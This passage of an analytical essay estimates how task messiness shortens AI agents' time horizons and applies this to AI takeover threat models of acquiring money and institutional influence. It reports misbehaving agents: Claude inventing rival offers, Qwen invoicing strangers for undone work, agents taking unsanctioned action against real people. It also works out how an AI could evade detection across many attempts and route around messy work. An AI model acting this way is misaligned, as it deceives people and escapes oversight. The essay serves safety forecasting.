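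| Reversibility | 0: the worker can restore any file | 1: repeating an experiment costs time and computing power |
| Scoring | 0: the tests decide | 3: reviewers often disagree, and the paper's value may take years to emerge |

The bug fix scores zero because of the conditions under which it is done. If the project's conventions were visible only in its existing files, and a maintainer also had to accept the code, the same repair would get one point for specification and two for scoring. With the example's weights, its discount would rise from 1 to 2.8.

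The research paper has 11 points, so the formula divides the agent's horizon by 45, cutting it from 40 hours to 53 minutes. The agent's chance of completing the 500-hour paper would be 0.4%, compared with 10% for a tidy task of that length. These figures show how quickly moderate penalties multiply, but they extend the formula far beyond any data, so they are no better as forecasts than METR's regression line was for research papers.

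A task's scores on each dimension are more useful than its total for deciding what to do about it. Sending payments from complete instructions might get three points for reversibility and none for anything else. Working from an undecided client's design brief might also get three points, all for specification. Having a person approve each payment would solve most of the first problem, but the design task would require talking to the client.

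### Estimating the weights from matched tasks

To estimate γ, evaluators can use a matched design, in which the same agents attempt two versions of one task, the second worse on a single dimension. Comparing success rates on different tidy and messy tasks works poorly because those tasks also differ in subject and in how familiar they are to the agent. *AgentOmnia* (2026), a framework for training and testing agents, similarly treats the ability and the source of difficulty as separate choices, so an evaluator can test the same ability with or without an irreversible action or a conflicting instruction.

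Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of the tidy versions and 40% of the versions whose feedback is two points worse. Its log-odds of success fall from 0.41 to −0.41. If people take equally long on both versions, the loss is 0.81 over two points, so γ is about 0.4 per point.

Existing experiments allow a few rough estimates.

- Review by METR's maintainers cost agents about 1 in log-odds, which gives a γ of 0.5 if the review counts as two points for scoring.
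- Deleting details from LHAW's coding tasks cost agents that could ask questions about 0.6, which gives a γ of 0.3 if the missing details count as two points for specification.
- Noise in Gaia2's scenarios cost GPT-5 a little over 0.5, which also gives about 0.3 if the noise adds two points for change.

The estimates depend on grades assigned after the fact, and the models are from 2024 and 2025. No comparable experiment gives a usable weight for feedback or reversibility.

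Evaluators would learn very little from a single pair of tasks. With eight attempts at each version and success rates near one half, the loss in log-odds has a standard error of about 1, which is larger than any effect in the example or the rough estimates. If the true effect also varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 1, evaluators need about 50 pairs to reduce the standard error to 0.2. For a change of two points, γ then has a standard error of 0.1.

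An estimate from a single task can even have the wrong sign. When METR made its folder-search task messier, people took more than twice as long, but o1 succeeded more often. The formula would give that change a total weight of about −1.3, as if the messiness had helped the agent.

The degraded version must also remain a fair test. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) advises that difficulty should come from the problem rather than the environment, because an agent may pass a task with tight resource limits on one computer set-up and fail it on a nearly identical one. If evaluators slow down a test to make feedback worse, they should extend the agent's time limit. If they delete a detail, someone should still be able to supply it, because otherwise the task becomes impossible rather than vague.

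Matched tasks can also show whether messiness acts like extra length. If it does, the loss in log-odds should be about the same on short and long tasks. Suppose messiness instead makes 40% of tasks impossible. Success would then fall from 95% to 57% on short tasks, a loss of 2.7 in log-odds, but from 30% to 18% on long tasks, a loss of only 0.7, so no single discount would describe the effect.

### Counting the same difficulty twice

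When messiness also slows people down, t rises, so the formula predicts a lower success rate even if γ is zero. The weight γ should account only for any further drop in success.

In the example with success rates of 60% and 40%, suppose people take 50% longer when feedback is worse. The extra time accounts for 0.6 × log₂ 1.5 = 0.35 of the 0.81 loss. Dividing the remaining 0.46 by the two points of messiness gives a γ of 0.23 per point instead of 0.4. Two points of messiness then mean a discount by a factor of 1.7, measured in hours of messy work.

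An evaluator could instead keep the time for the tidy version and use γ to account for the whole loss. The discount would then be 2.5, and the effective horizon would be measured in the hours people need for tidy versions of tasks. Both methods give the same prediction. Applying the 2.5 discount to a task whose length comes from people doing the messy version would be a mistake, because it would count their slower work twice.

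The rough estimates for LHAW and Gaia2 include the whole loss because nobody timed people on the harder versions. The estimate from the maintainers' review has a related problem, because METR used the same task lengths for passing the tests and for meeting a maintainer's standards, which may take a person longer.

### Other sources of error

Different kinds of messiness often occur together. In Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's data, a single underlying factor accounts for 69% of the variation across their eight scales. If two dimensions have a correlation of 0.8 in a set of unmatched tasks, the standard errors of their weights are about 1.7 times as large as they would be if the dimensions were uncorrelated. Matched versions of a task avoid this problem because evaluators change one dimension at a time.

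Changing one dimension at a time can't show how dimensions interact. Slow feedback may do little harm if the agent can undo its mistakes, and irreversible actions may be safe if the agent can test them first. If each problem alone lowers the log-odds of success by 0.6, the formula predicts that both together will lower them by 1.2, which gives a discount of four. But if they actually fall by 2.0, the discount is ten. To detect this interaction, evaluators need a tidy version of the task, one with only slow feedback, one with only irreversible actions, and one with both.

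If one rater is consistently a point stricter than another on all five dimensions, the horizon predicted from their grades is 5.7 times shorter with the weights from the example. These two raters could still rank every task in the same order and have a perfect correlation, so evaluators should compare the levels of their grades as well as the rankings. Random disagreement lowers the estimate of γ. If 30% of the variation in one person's grades is noise, the estimated weight will be about 30% too low. Averaging the grades of two such raters reduces the shortfall to about 18%.

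AI models could grade tasks far more cheaply than people. One of Zhou and colleagues' human raters needed 30 to 60 minutes to score 50 items on a single scale. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink found correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between three AI models' scores for individual tasks, but the models may make the same mistakes. An AI rater that sees only the written instructions may miss an office's unwritten rule or a disagreement between two managers. GPT-5.4's grades on about 25 factors hardly predicted newer agents' results on METR's tasks, so people who know the work should check at least some of the ratings.

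The greatest practical obstacle is the cost of testing people on long, messy tasks. If half of the attempts at the 500-hour paper succeed, three successes would take about 3,000 hours, more than all the human attempts in METR's 2025 paper combined. At $100 an hour, that is $300,000, not counting the cost of reviewing the results. Evaluators could instead estimate the weights on two-hour tasks, where they can afford many matched pairs, but they would then have to assume that a point of messiness has the same effect over two hours as over three months.

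## What does this imply for acquiring resources and influencing institutions?

In tests reported in the first week of December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a hardened simulated company network every time, but sold nothing when it ran five small businesses with real money. The break-in was more dangerous than running the businesses, but it was also less messy. If time horizons stay much shorter on messy work, an AI that had to earn money openly or win over institutions would take longer to become a threat. The delay would protect people less if the AI could choose a less messy route or fail many times without anyone noticing.

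### Why takeover scenarios involve money and influence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that resources help with almost any goal, so a highly capable AI system would have a reason to seek them. He thinks abilities such as generating wealth, hacking, and persuading states and organisations could help it take control. In one ending of the AI 2027 scenario, AI systems gain the trust of their developers and the US government through useful work. People then let them direct a huge expansion of robots and factories, and the systems turn on humanity once they no longer need people.

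Nobody appears to have measured a time horizon for acquiring resources or influencing institutions. Hacking has a measured horizon because a program can check whether an agent has broken in. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in February 2026 that the 80% horizon on its cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. AISI has since reported that newer models exceeded those trends, though it describes the set of tasks as narrow.

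To measure a time horizon for earning money, evaluators would have to choose a pass mark, such as a profit of $1,000, and pay people to keep trying until enough of them reached it. To measure one for influencing institutions, they would also need institutions that agreed to be targets.

### Grading the parts

Both activities have parts that differ greatly in messiness. The table grades some of these parts on the five scales described earlier. The grades are rough judgements about typical cases. The discounts are illustrative and use the same weight as before, 0.3 in log-odds per point, so every two points halve the horizon.

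| Activity | Specification | Feedback | Change | Reversibility | Scoring | Total | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing a clearly specified freelance job | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Running a small online business | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 11 |
| Raising money from an investor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 16 |
| Changing one person's mind in one conversation | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
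| Negotiating one contract | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 16 |
| Gaining a trusted role in an organisation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 11 | 45 |
| Changing an institution's policy | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 14 | 128 |

A business is easy to score by the money it makes, but that result comes late and depends partly on luck. An agent that sells nothing for three days can't tell whether the product is wrong, the advertisement is wrong, or it just needs to wait another week.

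Changing a policy is messy in almost every way. The agent may not know who really decides, which compromise to accept, or whether a friendly meeting changed anyone's mind. Opponents may organise once they notice the campaign. An official who catches the agent in a lie is unlikely to give it a second chance. If the agent does get a new rule adopted, the rule may achieve little because staff ignore it.

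All these jobs would be messier for an AI that was hiding its purpose, because it couldn't freely ask for help and would have to keep its story consistent for months.

The discount of 128 could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. It would be 11 if each point lowered the log-odds by 0.15, and over 3,000 if each point lowered them by 0.5. The larger discount would cut a 40-hour horizon to 44 seconds.

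### Businesses in simulation

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the best-known test of whether agents can make money, simulates a vending machine business. The paper found that results varied widely between runs of the same model. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to stock the machine, decided to close the business, and emailed a complaint about "unauthorized fees" when the daily charges continued.

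Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a harder version of the lab's original benchmark. An agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers, bargains with them by email, and decides what to stock. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and customers can demand refunds at any time.

GPT-6 Astra leads with an average final balance of $15,515. Epoch AI cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, roughly four times as much. The record has risen by about $822 a month. At that pace, models would need almost five more years to reach the human estimate, but exponential growth could get them there much sooner because the balance only has to double about twice.

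Vending-Bench results can't be converted into a time horizon, because the score is a sum of money and nobody has timed people doing the same job. But the simulated business can easily cover the cost of running the model. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol finished with $14,428 and used $104 of computing. An AI that could do this in real markets could pay to keep itself running.

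Competition made the task harder. When the three models ran machines at the same location, GPT-6 Sol's average balance was 27% lower than when it ran alone, Grok 4.7's was 25% lower and Claude Opus 5.5's was 12% lower. They played only four games, and some of the drop came from having to share customers.

*AutoVend* (2026) tested five agents on managing several vending machines, with a charge for each restocking visit. Four did worse than a simple, fixed set of rules for ordering stock. This offers limited reassurance, because an agent that can program could write such rules itself.

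A simulation may also give misleading results when a model recognises it. Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th on Vending-Bench 2 in November, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It remembered details from the benchmark's paper and suspected that a supplier's collapse was staged. It also placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. The low rank may reflect caution about the test as well as poor business sense.

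### Businesses with real money

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office. The first phase lost money, and Anthropic wrote afterward that it would not hire the agent for the job. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and more shops, in which weeks with losses largely disappeared.

One of the most useful changes was requiring the agent to look up the price and delivery time before promising anything. A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped much less. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, perhaps because both agents ran on the same model and had the same weaknesses.

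People still stocked the shelves and rescued the agents from bad deals. The shop's customers included Anthropic staff who enjoyed trying to trick the agents. Most shopkeepers face less trickery than this, but someone trying to gain power would probably face more determined opposition.

The newest test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, had no such help. Three models each started five real businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000, a bank account, a website and the ability to create more agents. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages, and the trial ended after 77 hours.

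| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

All 15 AI-run businesses lost money, and the model that sold nothing lost the least. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Andon Labs says GPT-6.2 Astra calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable, and that it based this conclusion more on pessimism than on data.

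The trial shows that these agents couldn't make money quickly under those rules. It shows little about what they could do in a year, because few new businesses recover their costs in 77 hours and no people attempted the same task for comparison. It also casts doubt on the simulated rankings, since Claude Fable 5.2 made nearly all the real sales despite doing poorly with the simulated vending machine.

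Asking people for donations may be easier than selling to them. In 2025, agents in the AI Village, a public experiment in which several models pursue open-ended goals, raised about $2,000 for charity. Viewers could talk to them, so the total doesn't show what the agents would have raised alone.

AISI's RepliBench benchmark separately tests the abilities an AI would need to copy itself without human help, including obtaining resources. This makes the results easier to score, but an agent that passes each test may still fail to combine the skills over several months.

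### One conversation or a long campaign

The evidence on influence comes mostly from single conversations. In a study AISI published in *Science* in December 2025, nearly 77,000 people discussed political issues with 19 AI models. Training models to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts up to 27%. The same methods tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

Inaccurate claims do a persuader little harm in a conversation that ends after a few minutes. In a campaign lasting months, an official's staff can check the claims, opponents can publicise the false ones, and the official may stop listening. Unlike participants in an experiment, an official also has to defend decisions to colleagues, lawyers or voters.

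A small effect on individuals can be negligible or decisive for an institution, depending on how divided the institution already is. Suppose a committee of nine decides by majority, and a conversation has a 10% chance of winning over each opponent. If all nine are opposed, the chance of winning a majority is about one in 1,100. If four already agree, only one of the other five has to be won over, and the chance is 41%. Persuasion studies therefore matter most for close decisions, including close elections, where an AI could talk to many people at once.

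Negotiation comes closer to institutional work because the other side has its own interests. In the vending machine simulation, Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes got a better price from a supplier by inventing cheaper offers from rivals. A real supplier might check those offers, or refuse to deal with the agent again. Andon Labs reports that GPT-6 Astra earned the most and never lied, so deception was not necessary for success.

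Anthropic has also had agents trade people's real belongings in an office marketplace, without consulting their owners once trading began. It ran the same market four times, but only one run led to an exchange of goods. Repeating the market helps separate skill from luck, but an AI trying to influence a ministry couldn't repeat a meeting and keep the best result.

Agents can themselves be easy to influence. During Project Vend, a staff member persuaded Claude, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the agent acting as CEO. Claude then confused the vote with an election and announced that an employee named Mihir was the new CEO. The people running the project had to intervene. These were 2025 models, but a similar weakness would be a serious handicap in politics, where many people would have reasons to mislead an AI.

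### Dangerous work can be tidy

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to take control of its research systems. According to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), they received only that objective and carried out original security research to achieve it.

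*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so its true success rate is probably at least 78%. Zorz gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

The task was difficult, but it would score only about two points for messiness. The goal was exact, a program could confirm success, and the network responded to each attempt almost immediately. It would get one point for feedback, because progress could still be hard to judge, and another because mistakes took time to repair. With the example weights, the discount is two, compared with 11 for running a small online business.

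Most of the test's limitations also made it tidier than a real attack. It had automated protection but no security staff to notice the intruder and respond. It had no real users, the developers' safeguards were off, and a set-up error gave the models better access than AISI intended. If defenders were watching, the grade for change would rise from zero to three. The grade for reversibility would rise from one to three, because the attack could end if they noticed a single mistake. That would bring the total to seven, the same as for the business.

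AISI's result is therefore strong evidence that an agent can do long, original and dangerous work in an environment that doesn't change, but weaker evidence about whether it could break into an organisation that is actively defending itself.

### How much time would a discount buy?

The next table shows how long agents would take to reach a horizon of 2,000 hours, about one working year, which might be the scale of a serious campaign to influence an institution. It starts from a benchmark horizon of 40 hours that doubles every 3.6 months, and applies three discounts to it. The figures are illustrative because nobody has measured the discount for such work or how fast agents are improving at it.

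| Discount | Effective horizon today | Time to a working year at the benchmark's growth rate | Time at half that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 hours | 2.2 years | 4.3 years |
| 16 | 2.5 hours | 2.9 years | 5.8 years |
| 128 | 19 minutes | 3.8 years | 7.6 years |

The middle row repeats the earlier forecast for OpenAI's delegated research, which probably involves less opposition than politics. If agents improve equally fast on both kinds of work, the largest discount adds only about two years to the benchmark's own date. Two years could still be valuable if developers and governments used them to improve safeguards.

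A 50% horizon may also be the wrong standard. An AI that can keep trying might need only a small chance of success on each attempt, while an AI that people would shut down after its first failure would need a very high chance.

Suppose an agent with a 2.5-hour effective horizon attempts a 40-hour job. The usual formula gives it a success rate, p, of 8.3%. After 30 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 93%. But if each failure has a probability e of exposing the AI, and exposure ends all further attempts, its chance of succeeding before anyone stops it is

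p / (p + (1 − p)e)

| Chance that a failure exposes the AI | Chance of success with a discount of 16 | Chance of success with a discount of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 90% | 60% |
| 5% | 64% | 23% |
| 20% | 31% | 7% |
| 50% | 15% | 3% |

An agent's lower ability on messy tasks provides lasting protection only if people are likely to notice its failures, because an undetected agent can compensate by making more attempts. When detection is good, the same loss of ability can make the agent several times less likely to succeed overall.

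Real attempts wouldn't be fully independent. Copies of one model tend to fail in the same way, which makes extra attempts less useful. GPT-5, for example, failed every attempt at a third of METR's tasks near its time horizon. But an AI might learn from its failures, which would give later attempts a better chance of success than the first.

Today's agents often fail visibly. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial in which seven models each had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing and used about $2,800 worth of computing. Grok 4.5 sent so much unwanted email that one recipient complained publicly. Email providers blocked Qwen 3.8's messages, so it began sending invoices to strangers for work it hadn't done.

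The trial supports both sides of the argument. Outsiders noticed the bad behaviour within three days, but blocking one channel only led Qwen to try another. The agents also had little reason to hide, and a more capable AI with a secret plan might be much harder to detect. In 2026, AISI found that agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The word "sustained" suggests that AISI didn't detect this immediately.

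### Ways around the messy parts

An AI seeking power might not need to do the messiest work. If several routes would serve its purpose, the relevant discount for messiness is the one that applies to the easiest route. For example, an AI that could break into a network as readily as GPT-6.2 Astra did might have little reason to build a profitable company.

But even when stealing resources is a tidy task, keeping them for months can be messy, because it means dealing with people who want them back. A bank can freeze stolen money, and a company can shut down a computer if it finds an intruder using it. A quick theft might help an AI get started, but it wouldn't provide the legal ownership and cooperation needed to build factories openly.

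Splitting the work among copies helps much more with money than with influence. If a thousand agents each earn $100, they have $100,000 in total, and none needs a time horizon longer than its own small job. But having a thousand agents write to the same minister doesn't give them the influence of a trusted adviser, and using so many might make the campaign easier to spot.

Running more copies of an agent also multiplies its losses. The 15 businesses in Andon Labs' trial lost an average of $183 each, so at that rate 1,000 businesses would lose $183,000. Once a single agent can reliably make a profit, the number of copies could suddenly matter a lot, at least until they compete for the same customers.

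An AI with money could also hire people for the parts it does badly, such as meeting officials. Its weakness at influencing institutions would then offer less protection. But hiring has its own difficulties, because employees need clear instructions and may report what they see. When someone reported shoplifting during Project Vend, Claude tried to hire that person as a security guard for $10 an hour. It had no authority to employ anyone, and the offer was well below California's minimum wage.

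Finally, people may give an AI resources and influence without the AI seeking them, as they do in AI 2027. A company that lets an agent manage its budget has given it control of money, even if the agent would be bad at raising any. Poor performance on messy work should make companies more cautious about this, but they may judge an agent mainly by how well it does routine tasks. Even in the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic withheld access to payments so that a person had to approve every purchase. A check like that can work regardless of the agent's time horizon, as long as people keep looking closely at what they approve.
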